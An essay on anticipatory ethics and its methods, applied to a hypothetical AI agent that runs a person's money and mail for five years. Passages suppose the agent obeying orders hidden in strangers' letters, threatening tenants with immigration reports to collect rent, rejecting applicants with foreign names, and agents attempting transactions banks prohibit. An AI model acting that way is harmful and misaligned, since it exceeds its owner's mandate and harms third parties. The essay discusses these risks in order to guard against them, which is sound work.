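# Ethical assessment of AI agent capabilities before they exist

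## What it means to assess a technology before it exists

Anticipatory ethics is the study of the ethical problems a technology may raise, done early enough to influence its development. Philosophers and social scientists have applied it to nanotechnology, gene editing, robots and many kinds of computing. The main argument for starting early, made by the philosopher Philip Brey in *Ethics of Emerging Technology* (2017), is that fundamental changes are very hard to make once companies have spent billions developing a technology in one particular way and society has settled around the result. Starting early gives ethicists more influence, but they have far less information about the technology.

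In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described what is now called Collingridge's dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

The car was one of Collingridge's own cases. In July 1906 a member of the British parliament asked the government about the danger to health and damage to property caused by dust from motor traffic. The minister replied that he had passed such complaints to the Royal Commission on Motor Cars (Hansard, 1906). The commission reported the same month and, according to The Spectator (1906), recommended a limit of twelve miles an hour in towns and at dangerous corners, a stronger duty on drivers to stop after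 an accident, and better roads paid for out of motor taxes. These remedies addressed harms that anyone standing by a road could see. Remedies for exhaust pollution took much longer. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes the usual sequence, in which millions of dirty cars went on the road before the cleanup began, and by then everyone with a stake in the status quo resisted it.

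The same article gives reasons to think the dilemma is less severe than its strongest statements imply. New machines often cause harm in familiar ways, such as through known fuels and pollutants, so regulators who understand the chemistry can act without understanding the machine. The article also lists kinds of risk that have proved hard to manage, including risks that depend on how people and institutions respond to an innovation, and risks from capabilities that are diffuse and weakly defined. AI agents look hard to manage for both reasons. Genus and Stirling list remedies Collingridge proposed besides foresight, such as keeping several technical options open and choosing systems that tolerate error. Forecasting the ethical problems is one response to the dilemma, and its value has to be judged against these others.

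### Agents, and three ways of not existing

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with little human direction. A chatbot can answer a question about flights, while an agent asked to get someone to Lisbon by Friday searches for flights, compares them, buys a ticket, and rebooks if the airline cancels. As of December 2026, agents work alone or in large teams and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

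Here, a capability is something a system can do reliably under stated conditions, whether or not people use it for that. Calling a capability nonexistent can mean several things. One example is running a small firm's accounts for a year with nobody checking. Possibly no system has ever done this, even in a demonstration. A system may have done it in a trial but get one year in four wrong. Or a company may have a system that does it reliably but hasn't released it, or has released it but found no firms willing to let it run their accounts.

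The evidence available to an ethicist depends on how far the capability has been developed. If nobody has demonstrated it, the ethicist has to argue from the underlying techniques and from human comparisons, such as what goes wrong when a bookkeeper works unsupervised. If a system exists but is unreliable, the ethicist can study its errors. If it is reliable but nobody has deployed it, researchers can test it directly, and the main unknown is what people will do with it. But by then the developer has spent its money and fixed much of the design. *Ethical Foresight Analysis* (Floridi and Strait, 2020), a review of foresight methods, cites Katie Shilton's related observation that design teams usually need a finished prototype before they can begin an ethical evaluation, so some of the choices they should be evaluating are already set. Collingridge's dilemma therefore arises within a single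 project, well before any product reaches the public.

### Generic problems and projected ones

In *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, Brey (2012) distinguishes two ways to say something dependable about a product that does not yet exist.

The generic approach covers only problems that nearly any version of the technology would bring. While engineers were still developing nuclear energy, people already knew that every design would leave radioactive waste, so they could debate the ethics of waste without knowing what a power station would look like. Similarly, any use of genetic technology would involve altering genetic material, and some people objected to that in itself.

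In the forecasting approach, the ethicist predicts what products a technology will lead to and how people will use them, or borrows other people's predictions, and then examines those products and uses. Brey's example is nanoparticles that deliver drugs to a chosen place in the body. If these particles will be widely available to doctors and patients, the ethicist can ask now what problems their use would create.

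One generic claim about agents is that some of their mistakes will take effect before a person notices them, since agents are partly defined by how little human direction they need. An example of a forecast is that landlords will use agents to negotiate rents and that tenants without one will pay more. The forecast is much more useful to a legislator, but it can be wrong in more ways. Landlords may not want such agents, tenants may get them first, or a court may forbid the practice.

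Generic claims are therefore safer, but there are few of them, and they may not be the important ones. Brey remarks that the fundamental ethical issues of nuclear technology probably matter less than the specific issues of nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. For this reason he prefers forecasting, "to the extent that forecasts can be reliable", and bases his own method, anticipatory technology ethics, on it. The method examines the technology, the artifacts made from it and their applications. Its results depend heavily on how reliable the forecasts are. Floridi and Strait recall that people first expected the telephone to serve mainly for broadcasting music, and an ethical assessment based on that forecast would have focused on the wrong use.

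### The methods on offer

Elin Palm and Sven Ove Hansson proposed ethical technology assessment in 2006. In their method, the assessor talks with the developers repeatedly, from early research until well after launch, and feeds the concerns back into the design. They chose this over a single grand forecast because they wanted to avoid guessing at the future. A checklist of nine topics guides the conversations, including privacy, sustainability, control and power, and "impact on human values". Brey criticizes the method for being vague about what the assessor should find out and how, and for leaving autonomy and informed consent off the list. Floridi and Strait worry that if the assessor talks mostly to developers, a concern that is obvious to outsiders may never come up.

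Techno-ethical scenarios, a method that Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding published in 2010, look further ahead and, unlike most other methods, account for how a technology can change the moral standards by which people later judge it. The analyst first describes the technology and the moral beliefs, practices and rules that now surround it. The analyst then lists likely controversies, using the patterns of argument that recur whenever a new technology arrives (it won't work, it will harm someone, the benefits will go to the rich). Finally, the analyst judges which resolution is most plausible and writes the story of how society reaches it. The 2010 paper applies the method to medical experiments on human beings in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2030, a period now mostly over. Brey objects that such a scenario predicts what people will argue about, but some serious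 problems never cause an argument, and some arguments rest on a misunderstanding of the technology.

Floridi and Strait, then both at Oxford, reviewed six families of method, including these two. The third gathers single predictions from a crowd. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds until they agree on a list. In a prediction market, participants bet on outcomes. Floridi and Strait found no recorded case of anyone using a prediction market to forecast the ethical outcomes of a technology, which is unfortunate because a market produces dated, checkable numbers. The fourth is technology assessment, the older practice behind Palm and Hansson's method. It ranges from expert reports for governments to long-running panels of citizens, and it suits public planning better than companies developing secret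 products. The fifth is ETICA, a European project that drew its ethical issues largely from existing texts about emerging technologies and ranked them for policymakers. The sixth is Brey's anticipatory technology ethics. Floridi and Strait think it combines the best features of the others but is slow, costly and unclear about where its material should come from.

They conclude that a company cannot use any of these methods to decide which ethical framework to adopt. They also find that ethical foresight tends to fail as a one-off exercise, because circumstances change and the analysis becomes outdated.

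### Whether the methods work

Floridi and Strait review the strengths and weaknesses of each forecasting method but report no test of accuracy. They state that successful methods forecast small, local moral changes more reliably than changes in institutions or abstract principles. Their reason is sensible, that local changes involve fewer unknowns, but they give no figures to support the claim.

Brey writes in his 2017 chapter that foresight studies have often been "completely off" and that nobody had yet thoroughly tested current methods. He thinks they do better over one to five years than over thirty. He also says that most foresight analysts no longer claim to predict the future, and instead describe futures that are possible or plausible. This may well be a better way to prepare for surprises, but it makes a track record harder to establish, because an analyst who called a future plausible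 isn't proven wrong if it never arrives.

Eight years later, Diefenbach, Stoll and Ullrich (2025) reviewed about 150 sources in *Critical Foresight of Human-Computer Interaction* and selected 40 methods for finding the harmful consequences of new technology. They classify the methods by the data they need, intended users, time horizon, cost, and whether they focus on bad outcomes or on good and bad alike, but still not by accuracy. The closest they come is citing a 2004 paper by Gunther Tichy for the finding that experts are over-optimistic in technology assessment and foresight. Partly to counter such optimism, they recommend deliberately focusing on dark outcomes, and they suggest that a light assessment may be better than none. That is hard to know without a record of the methods' accuracy. Deliberately looking for bad outcomes should turn up more imaginary problems as well as more real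 ones, and a team with only one afternoon for ethics would waste it by working on an imaginary problem.

*What is anticipatory ethics about?*, an unsigned blog post from HLRS, a computing centre in Stuttgart, makes the bluntest complaint. It objects that neither Brey nor the reviewers who followed him evaluated the performance of any forecasting method, and then asserts that these methods do no better than chance. The objection is a fair criticism of the reviews described here, but the claim about chance is as untested as the claims the post attacks. Someone may also have published a careful retrospective evaluation of a forecasting method that these few reviews don't mention.

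### Judging old predictions

There is no established score for such assessments, so each case below compares one earlier assessment with events up to December 2026. The verdicts are original judgements, except where the text names a published evaluation.

Suppose an ethicist wrote in 2010 that by 2020 household robots would pass recordings of family life to advertisers. There are four possible verdicts:

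- The prediction came about, if robots did this on a meaningful scale.
- It came about in another form, if the recordings reached advertisers from telephones or loudspeakers instead.
- It was a false alarm, if nothing of the kind happened within the period the assessment covered.
- It is too vague to judge, if all the ethicist wrote was that robots would raise privacy issues.

The second verdict should apply only when the harm and the people who suffer it are as predicted and just the device or the route is different. If the harm or the people differ too, the prediction was about something else.

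Judging an assessment also means counting its misses, the serious problems that occurred within its subject and period but that it did not mention. Ignoring misses would favour a cautious author who makes one safe prediction, while ignoring false alarms would favour an author who lists everything. It also matters whether anyone acted on each warning, since the purpose of assessing early was to change something. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that formal technology assessments and environmental impact assessments have rarely informed collective decisions in advance, and that many were reduced to procedural requirements.

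Hindsight is the most familiar problem in this kind of assessment. Someone who knows what happened will see predictions of it in old sentences that no reader at the time would have taken that way. The best protection is to establish what the author wrote, when, and about what period before looking at what happened. Hindsight also distorts judgments about misses. A problem that looks obvious in 2026 may have depended on an invention that nobody in 2010 had reason to expect. It is still a miss, because people were harmed and had no warning, but it reflects less badly on the author than missing a problem already visible in the laboratory.

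Vague wording is a less noticeable problem. One sample conclusion in Brey's 2017 chapter is that a technology X is likely to lead to applications that harm privacy. He means it as a template, but many finished assessments contain sentences that are barely more specific, and this one will come true for almost any digital product. A checklist topic such as "impact on human values" is even weaker, because nothing that happens could count against it. A prediction is too vague to judge unless it gives some idea of who does what to whom, and the text or its context implies a time period.

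The last trap is the self-defeating prediction, a warning that proves wrong because people acted on it. Such warnings are hard to judge afterwards, as civilian nuclear power shows. In the 1970s many people regarded it as the leading example of catastrophic risk. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the harm since then has fallen far short of those expectations, even counting Chernobyl, with roughly 35 deaths soon after the accident and about 4,000 projected from cancer. The warnings could be called a false alarm or, equally, a success, since engineers built many layers of protection into the plants because nearly everyone took the danger seriously. Acting on a warning can also cause harm. The article attributes the public's very low exposure at Fukushima in 2011 to an aggressive evacuation, which itself led to about fifty deaths among the old and the ill.

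Authors could excuse any failed warning by claiming that people acted on it in time. A prediction that did not come true therefore counts as a false alarm unless there is evidence that particular people took particular steps in response, early enough and on a large enough scale to have prevented the harm.

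## Anticipatory technology ethics applied to an agent that manages a person's affairs

Brey describes anticipatory technology ethics (ATE) in enough detail for others to try it on an AI agent. In a second paper, *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT* (2012), he sorts ethical problems by type and works through a short example from computing.

### The levels and their sources

At the technology level, the ethicist studies a collection of techniques that share a purpose, a field or a feature, and ignores the products. Nuclear technology, in this sense, is the set of techniques for splitting and fusing atomic nuclei. The artifact level covers what people build with the techniques, such as reactors, bombs, X-ray imaging and smoke detectors. Brey also includes procedures at this level, such as irradiating food. An application is a particular way of using or setting up an artifact. The same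 service robot might do household chores, assist a disabled person or work in a factory, and each is a separate application.

A problem at the technology or artifact level can be inherent, meaning that some feature is controversial in itself, as altering DNA is in genetic engineering. It can be consequential, meaning that it follows from nearly every use, as greenhouse gases follow from driving petrol cars. It can also be a specific risk, such as the chance that a phone company will track its customers through their phones. At the application level, Brey asks whether the intended use is right (fertility treatment for older women), what side effects the user experiences (violent games may make some players more aggressive), and how the use affects everyone else (a factory's emissions harm its neighbours).

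The ethicist consults engineers about the technology level, and Brey thinks this will usually be enough. The artifact and application levels need forecasts. The ethicist should start with existing forecasting studies, then run surveys and round tables with experts, including historians and sociologists of technology and people who work in marketing. Science fiction can also supply ideas, as long as someone checks whether they are feasible. If these sources are not enough, ethicists may have to do their own forecasting. Ideally they would predict which products and uses will appear in each area of life, and when, though Brey accepts that many studies will lack the time and money for that.

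### From descriptions to recommendations

In the identification stage, the ethicist compares each description with a checklist of values. Brey's checklist has four parts, covering harms, rights, justice, and well-being and the common good. A word like "privacy" is too vague for this comparison, so the ethicist first turns it into observable conditions. Information privacy, for instance, becomes the right to control who gets access to information about oneself, and the ethicist then asks whether people would still have that control once the product was in use. Because no checklist is complete, Brey also recommends reading the existing literature and asking the people concerned. He notes that most checklists would miss the question of whether advanced robots should have rights.

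In the evaluation stage, the ethicist assesses how serious each problem would be, how likely it is to become a significant issue in society, and which values conflict. The ethicist may stop there or go on to recommend changes to the design, propose how to divide responsibility among designers, sellers, users and government, or advise policymakers.

### The case, and whether it already exists

Suppose an agent handles one person's money, contracts and correspondence for five years, and nobody reviews its decisions. No product on sale in December 2026 does this reliably. The nearest is probably Muse, a personal agent launched in September. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it remembers details about its owner, uses stored passwords, fills in forms, negotiates and pays. But it asks for approval before it sends an email or buys anything, and it keeps a full record for the owner to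 inspect.

Other products have fewer powers or a narrower job. Rocket Money's agent Rowan texts customers when it spots a possible saving and then acts on it, according to PYMNTS's *This AI Agent Ends Subscriptions Without a Phone Call* (2026). Keverenge's *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (2026) describes a service that can read a customer's bank transactions but cannot move money. Payouts.com sells companies' finance departments agents that send payments and ask a person when a decision falls outside preset limits, as Bacudo reports in *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* (2026).

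Another obstacle is that agents of this kind are too new to have a five-year record to examine. Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) describes Muse as one of the first mass-market agents from a major technology company. Developers could simulate five years of bills and letters in an afternoon, but simulated swindlers may be easier to resist than real ones. Companies have built most of the agent's parts, but nobody has shown that the complete agent works.

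### Problems that any such agent would bring

Engineers can already describe the techniques fairly well. The agent would most likely run on a large language model, a system that learns from huge quantities of text to produce more of it. The model would be connected to software for taking actions and to a store of notes. *Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), an encyclopedia entry, also recommends starting from how the technology works, and warns of a tendency to rely on speculative claims about future systems. The problems below mostly result from the job of managing a person's affairs, whatever techniques the agent uses.

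Two ethical problems are inherent in an agent that manages a person's affairs. First, the agent has to read its owner's letters, which might include one in which his sister describes her illness. By Brey's definition she loses some privacy, because she did not choose to give the agent access. Second, the agent makes contracts that no human has read. Its owner agreed to the general arrangement, perhaps years earlier, but he cannot give informed consent to a particular loan or lease without knowing its terms. It may also be unclear who is to blame when such a contract goes wrong, which philosophers call the responsibility gap.

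The main consequential problem is uncorrected error. An agent that makes 20 decisions a day, including every bill and reply, will make 36,500 in five years. If it is right 99.9 percent of the time, it will get about 37 of them wrong, and at 99.99 percent, about four. Most of these mistakes would be trivial, but each stands until somebody outside complains, and later decisions build on it. An agent that wrongly records a pension as cancelled might draw on its owner's savings for years to replace the income.

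The owner also changes, since over five years people fall out with friends or decide they would rather travel than save. Few people would tell the agent about every such change, and an owner who never looks at its decisions won't notice that it is still giving to a charity he has come to dislike. He will also know less and less about his own affairs, which makes it harder to take them back. Brey's checklist covers this under harm to human capabilities.

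An agent that handles correspondence is exposed to fraud because it acts on messages from strangers, some of whom lie. Language models increase the risk because the owner's instructions and a stranger's letter both reach the model as text, so the model can treat words in the letter as an order. Ordinary deception would threaten any agent that reads mail, but engineers may one day find a technique that keeps orders and letters apart. The ethicist should therefore record the failure to separate them as a property of present techniques, with a date.

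### A product with a memory, passwords and the power to sign

To go further, the ethicist has to describe the future product. Suppose it remembers everything it has handled, holds the owner's passwords, can sign in the owner's name, and needs no approval for its decisions. The first two features are modest extensions of Muse, while the last two are real forecasts. The argument for them is that people buy an agent to save time, and approving its decisions uses up some of that time. The preset limits in the Payouts.com product look like an intermediate stage, since a customer who has had no trouble for a year may well raise them.

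Some large banks object to agents having access to customers' accounts. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or carry out transactions there. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises, and it thinks a person should approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase also plans to block agents. These banks have a commercial motive too, because an agent could move idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest. Some customers are already using agents without permission. According to Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*, banks have found agents in customers' accounts, some of them attempting transactions that the banks' rules prohibit.

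So the product could be technically possible and still fail to get the access it needs. A bank might also offer its own version, with the bank's interests built in. A full ATE study would put this question to a panel of experts. Based only on the products and the banks' statements, unreviewed agents with wide powers seem likely enough to be worth assessing, but too uncertain to base plans on.

A complete memory puts a person's whole life in one record, which a thief, a divorce lawyer or an insurer would want. It also preserves mistakes. The owner of a Muse can tell it to forget something, but that only helps if they know what it has stored.

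Meta keeps the user's passwords in secure storage, so that Muse can use them without seeing them, and a separate program called the Sentinel has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. This should make the passwords much harder to steal. It gives less protection against a false invoice, because an agent that accepts one logs in correctly and pays the wrong person. To stop the payment, the Sentinel would have to recognise that the invoice was false when the agent had not.

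An agent that signs a contract in its owner's name leaves the other party unsure whom they are dealing with, and deleting the agent would not undo the contract. A builder who takes on a kitchen job may not know that the customer has never seen the plans, and may find out only when the customer disputes the bill.

The vendor also creates problems. It will probably replace the underlying model several times in five years, so the agent that signs in the fourth year may behave quite differently from the one its owner tried out and trusted. The vendor could also take commissions and steer purchases towards the companies that pay them. Meta offers most of what people need from Muse free of charge, and states that Muse does not share conversations with its advertising systems. Another vendor might choose differently, and the techniques do not determine that choice.

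### A landlord and a retired teacher

At the application level, different people use the same product. One is a busy landlord with twelve flats, whose agent collects the rent, arranges repairs and chooses tenants. The other is a retired teacher who sets up her agent in the month after she is diagnosed with dementia, while she still understands what she is agreeing to.

The landlord's intended use is unobjectionable. He runs some risk himself, since he may have to answer in court for an unlawful eviction notice that he never read. But he can go back to managing his own affairs at any time, though the tedious work would take up some of his weekends, and he will hear from angry tenants and the tax office if things go badly enough.

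The landlord's tenants are worse placed than he is. When the heating fails in January, a tenant has nobody to ring and must write to the agent, which has instructions to keep costs down and spends a week collecting quotes. Rejected applicants for a flat are in a still weaker position, because the agent may have learned to turn down people with foreign names and no one checks its choices. The applicants see only their own refusals, so they can't detect the pattern either.

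The teacher's arrangement with the agent changes as her illness advances. In the first year she could check the agent's work if she wanted to. By the third she can no longer check it or meaningfully withdraw her consent. Brey described a version of this problem in 2012. His worked example was ambient intelligence, meaning homes and other places full of sensors and computers that respond to the people in them, including fridges that buy food on their own. He pointed out that such devices might ask their users for consent, which young children and some adults with mental impairments cannot give. An approval step like the one in Muse, which is the main protection for most users, would therefore protect the teacher least, because she would approve anything.

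Suppose she tells the agent in the first year never to lend money to acquaintances, and in the third year tells it to send $8,000 to a man she met at church. If the agent follows the new instruction, any convincing stranger can empty her account. If it follows the old one, software is overruling her about her own money based on a note, with no court or relative involved. The product's designer has to choose one of these behaviors, if only by default.

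An agent that works well can also hide its user's dementia. Other people often notice the illness through its effects, such as unpaid bills and muddled letters. If the agent pays the bills and writes good letters, a daughter who lives abroad and receives a cheerful email every Sunday may take much longer to learn how ill her mother is.

Without the agent, the teacher may lose her electricity because she forgot to pay the bill, or depend on a nephew who takes her money. Even a poor agent could be better than that, so the assessment has to compare it with the help she would otherwise get.

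### Ranking the findings

The teacher's situation ranks highest in the evaluation. The harm could be severe, it would probably affect many users whose dementia advances while the agent is running, and the users best placed to notice it are losing the ability to do so. Fraud comes next, followed by the treatment of tenants and applicants. The privacy of correspondents matters less, because people already expect that a secretary or a spouse may read what they write. The sharpest conflict of values is between the teacher's privacy and her safety, since alerting her daughter would reveal finances she may have wanted to keep private.

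The table shows how much each finding depends on prediction. All of them assume that the agent exists and that somebody uses it.

| Finding | Level | What the ethicist has to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads letters from people who did not agree to it | Technology | Nothing |
| It makes contracts that no human being has read | Technology | Nothing |
| Some mistakes stand for months or years | Technology | Nothing, though their number depends on the error rate |
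| Strangers try to deceive it | Technology | Nothing for ordinary fraud; for hidden orders, that present techniques remain in use |
| One record holds the owner's whole life | Artifact | That vendors store everything |
| The agent pays a false invoice with the right password | Artifact | That banks let agents make payments |
| The other party cannot tell who signed | Artifact | That agents sign in the owner's name |
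| The vendor steers purchases | Artifact | How vendors will earn their money |
| Tenants cannot reach a human being | Application | That landlords provide no other contact |
| A user with advancing dementia can no longer withdraw consent | Application | Nothing about the product |
| Good letters and paid bills hide her illness | Application | That relatives rely on letters and get no other warning |

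Brey connects forecasting with the artifact and application levels. That is right for the artifact findings, but the finding about consent rests on the usual course of dementia, which doctors know far better than anyone knows the next generation of products. An ethicist could have reached this finding without a panel of technology experts, by asking who would use such an agent and what happens to them in five years.

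One design recommendation is to let the teacher name a second person at the start, who would receive a warning when the teacher's spending or instructions changed sharply. Large contracts could also wait a week before taking effect, and the agent could disclose that it is an agent when it signs. The vendor could take responsibility for errors and changes of model, and the user for the original instructions. The bank's share of responsibility would still have to be settled. Legislators could give tenants the right to reach a human being.

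Nearly all of this restores some human review, which amounts to rejecting the case as first described. The review can be light. Checking one percent of 36,500 decisions would mean looking at 73 a year, and the findings suggest choosing new contracts, large transfers and anything that contradicts an earlier instruction.

### Where the levels fit agents badly

The worked case treated "language model" as a technique and "the agent" as a product, but the two are harder to separate in practice. Muse runs on Muse Spark, a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task. Muse Spark is an artifact by Brey's definition, since Meta built it and it produces a desired result when someone operates it properly. But companies also build other products on general-purpose models, and a fault in the model then appears in all of them, as radioactive waste does with every reactor. For AI, the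 two levels normally blend. Brey concedes in a footnote that this happens when people define a technology by the thing it makes, as with fuel cells.

The classification determines whom the ethicist consults. The ethicist can classify a problem by asking whether it would disappear if the vendor switched to another company's model. A tendency to turn down people with foreign names might disappear, so it belongs to the artifact, but the agent would still need to read private letters, so that problem belongs to the technology. However, engineers know less than the method assumes. They often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training, so studying the technology level requires experiments as well as interviews.

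The term "application" raises a deeper difficulty. Brey defines an application as a use or configuration of an artifact, and he finds applications by varying the users, their purposes and the setting. Suppose the landlord tells his agent to reduce the unpaid rent. It could send reminders or offer to let tenants pay in instalments. It could also write to a tenant's employer or threaten to report a family to the immigration authorities. The agent chooses among these means of achieving the landlord's purpose, and it needs only email for any of them.

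Brey's scheme would class the harm as an unintended consequence for people other than the user, like the factory's emissions. The scheme is weaker at helping the ethicist find that harm. A chemist can work out a factory's emissions from the process it runs, but the agent may choose a different means each time, so an ethicist could list every kind of user and every purpose without identifying the threat. To address this, the ethicist can also ask, for each purpose, which means are available to the agent and which of those would be wrong no matter who ordered them. The full list of means would be endless, but it becomes shorter once the ethicist knows what the product can do, which is a reason to settle the agent's powers before studying its uses.

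### The revisions of 2023 and 2025

Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues (2023), in *From speculation to reality*, revised the method after using it in TechEthos, a European project on climate engineering, neurotechnologies and digital extended reality (which includes virtual reality). They too found the boundaries between the levels unclear. They also objected that the method relied heavily on experts, dealt poorly with time, gave too little weight to foresight and concentrated on bad consequences.

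Umbrello and colleagues replaced the three levels with five: technology family, technology, technique, application and use case. Climate engineering is a family, carbon capture and storage is a technology within it, and capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air is a technique, which a company might use at a particular site. Separating applications from use cases helps here, because managing affairs for a person with dementia raises additional problems. But the product no longer has its own level, even though several findings about the agent came from its memory, its passwords and its power to sign. General-purpose models don't fit well either, because the scheme defines a technology partly by its goals, and such a model has no particular goal.

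Umbrello and colleagues' most debatable change is to replace "likely" futures with "plausible" ones. They argue that calling a future likely always raises the question of who thinks so and on what evidence. The question is a good one, but the ethicist can answer it by naming the forecaster, the evidence and the date. An unreviewed agent is plausible whether or not the banks keep it out, but it is much more likely if they let it in, and a company deciding how much to spend on safeguards needs to know the difference. Findings are also hard to rank without likelihoods, and the six steps that Umbrello and colleagues propose end in a set of design questions with no separate stage for ranking.

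Two other changes clearly improve the method. Considering benefits as well as harms lets us compare the agent with the dishonest nephew. Including non-experts would probably turn up problems that engineers and forecasters miss. For example, a tenant who has waited for a boiler repair knows things about landlords that a roboticist doesn't. The paper's treatment of time is weaker. It suggests studying the stories people tell about technology and accepting that some moral reasoning stays hidden, but neither would have helped anyone see that the teacher's position changes between the first year and the third.

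*An Ethical Framework for Emerging Technologies* (Bhalla, Brooks and colleagues, 2025) combines this revision with futures studies and with ethical impact assessment, in which developers and policymakers work through ethical questions with the people affected. The resulting TechEthos Anticipatory Ethics Model (TEAeM) has eleven elements, which users may take in any order. Part of the evidence behind it came from a game about values that the project's partners played with members of the public in six countries.

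One element is a comparison between using a technology and not using it, which makes the question about the nephew a regular part of the assessment. Another is continuing contact with developers while they work. This suits an agent whose vendor keeps replacing the model, because an assessment of the first version is of little use for judging the fourth. A third is an efficacy study, in which the assessors return later to check, for example, whether developers changed what they do. Such a study would measure the assessment's influence but not whether the predicted problems occurred, so a team could score well by persuading developers to guard against problems that would never have happened.

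Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their model or adopted it in industry. Both revisions grew out of technologies, such as carbon capture plants, that mostly do what their designers set them to do. Neither revision adds a step for identifying the means that an agent might choose on its own to meet a target.

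## Nanotechnology and the charge of speculation

All the findings about the personal agent start with an "if", because nobody has built the complete agent. In the 2000s many ethicists reasoned the same way about nanotechnology, engineering with structures measured in billionths of a metre. In *If and Then*, the philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann (2007) called such work speculative ethics, meaning ethical debate that treats a merely possible technology as if it were on its way. He gave three arguments against it. A critic could use any of them against debates about future AI agents, and enough time has passed to check some of his examples.

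### A field that outran its subject

In 2003 three researchers in Toronto warned that the science of nanotechnology was advancing faster than work on its ethics. Promoters of nanotechnology also wanted ethicists involved. According to *From Nano to Quantum* (Shelley-Egan and De Jong, 2025), they had seen the public's reaction to genetically modified food and hoped to address similar concerns from the start. By 2009 the ethics of nanotechnology, as a new field, had its own journal, at least ten books and more than a hundred papers and reports.

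Much of the early work in nanoethics took its approach from bioethics. But The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* (2007) pointed out that the subjects of bioethics already existed when the field began in earnest in the 1960s, since doctors had long been treating patients, while nanoethicists often discussed things that nobody had made.

Nordmann collected examples. James Moor and John Weckert suggested in 2004 that somebody might one day tap a person's brain without their knowledge. They said reading thoughts might be difficult, but picking up signs of anger or sexual arousal rather easy. In 2006 German lawyers and data protection experts met to discuss whether brain images need legal protection. The same year, The Guardian described a future thirty years away in which people would live to 110 and routinely use brain implants, and called it the most conservative scenario for human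 enhancement. Others debated molecular manufacturing, in which machines would build goods molecule by molecule. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wanted society to prepare for the worldwide abundance that would follow.

Nordmann objected to ethical debate about capabilities that would require profound scientific breakthroughs. He thought existing products and procedures, such as Viagra and cosmetic surgery, deserved ethical attention, and he accepted that the toxicity of nanoparticles was a real problem.

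### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann's first argument concerns a mistake in reasoning. It is legitimate to say that if we could ever stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But some people shorten this into an accusation, that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder today. Step by step, the argument against them runs as follows:

1. A conditional states what would follow from a capability, without stating that the capability will arrive.
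2. Someone uses the consequence to demand action now, such as funding, a law or an ethical debate.
3. The demand is reasonable only if the capability is likely to arrive within some relevant period.
4. Nobody has shown that it is, so the demand has no support, however serious the consequence would be.

One way people hide the gap is by extending a trend. According to the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop, paralysed patients could send 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, from their brains to a computer, up from 2 bits in 2002, and at a similar rate of progress might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. Neither exponential nor linear growth from these figures gives that date. Speech runs at roughly 150 words a minute, or about 6,000 bits if each letter takes eight. Twentyfold growth every four years would have reached that speed by about 2013, while a steady yearly gain of 9.5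 bits a minute would have reached only about 22 letters a minute by 2020.

Another way is to make the new technology look like the old. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan said that agriculture, plumbing and clothes are all attempts to transcend our nature, which makes brain implants sound like the next small step. Nordmann replied that plumbing makes the world easier to manage for people with limited bodies, but does not remove their limits.

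People can also shift the burden of proof. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that assuming artificial intelligence to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He concluded that we should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann read this as moving from "we cannot rule it out" to "it is as likely as not", and called the prospect "incredible". This reading is uncharitable, because Bostrom's main point was that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could turn out to be false. Nordmann contrasted this reasoning with the response to global warming, where people had convinced themselves that the trend was real before they looked for remedies.

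Step 3 is too strict, because the severity of a harm matters as well as its probability. Suppose one problem has an even chance of harming 1,000 people, and another has a one in a thousand chance of harming ten million. The expected harm is 500 people in the first case and 10,000 in the second, so an ethicist who studied only likely problems would choose the wrong one. But if the second chance is really one in a million, the expected harm falls to ten people. In 2007 nobody could tell whether the chance of molecular manufacturing upsetting the world economy was closer to one in a thousand or one in a million. A severe outcome can therefore justify some early work on an unlikely technology, which should start by narrowing down the probability.

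Nordmann accepts part of this. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* (2014), he approves of firefighters training for an airliner crashing into a nuclear power plant. He thinks they can do this sensibly because versions of such accidents have happened before. A new kind of technology may have no precedent, or only a disputed one.

In *Responsibility through Anticipation?* (2022), the philosopher Sergio Urueña replies that Nordmann treats all thinking about the future as prediction. Urueña distinguishes prediction from three other kinds. An analyst can choose a future to reach or avoid and plan backwards from it. The analyst can also compare several futures to learn from their differences, which makes it harder to assume that one of them will happen. Finally, the analyst can study the visions that people already promote and ask who benefits from them, a method Nordmann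 also recommends. Urueña admits that any of these exercises can go wrong, depending on how people conduct it.

### Scarce attention

The second argument is that speculation about an incredible future does harm even if nobody acts on it, because it wastes attention. Ethicists have a limited number of working hours, and the public will worry about only so many things. The time and concern they give to that future are unavailable for present developments, some of which are important and neglected.

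Nordmann's best example is deep-brain stimulation, in which doctors implant electrodes that send signals into the brain. Switching on the electrodes lets some patients with tremors or severe depression resume a nearly normal life, and it can also change their mood. Doctors were already using this treatment while ethicists discussed machines that might one day read signals from the brain.

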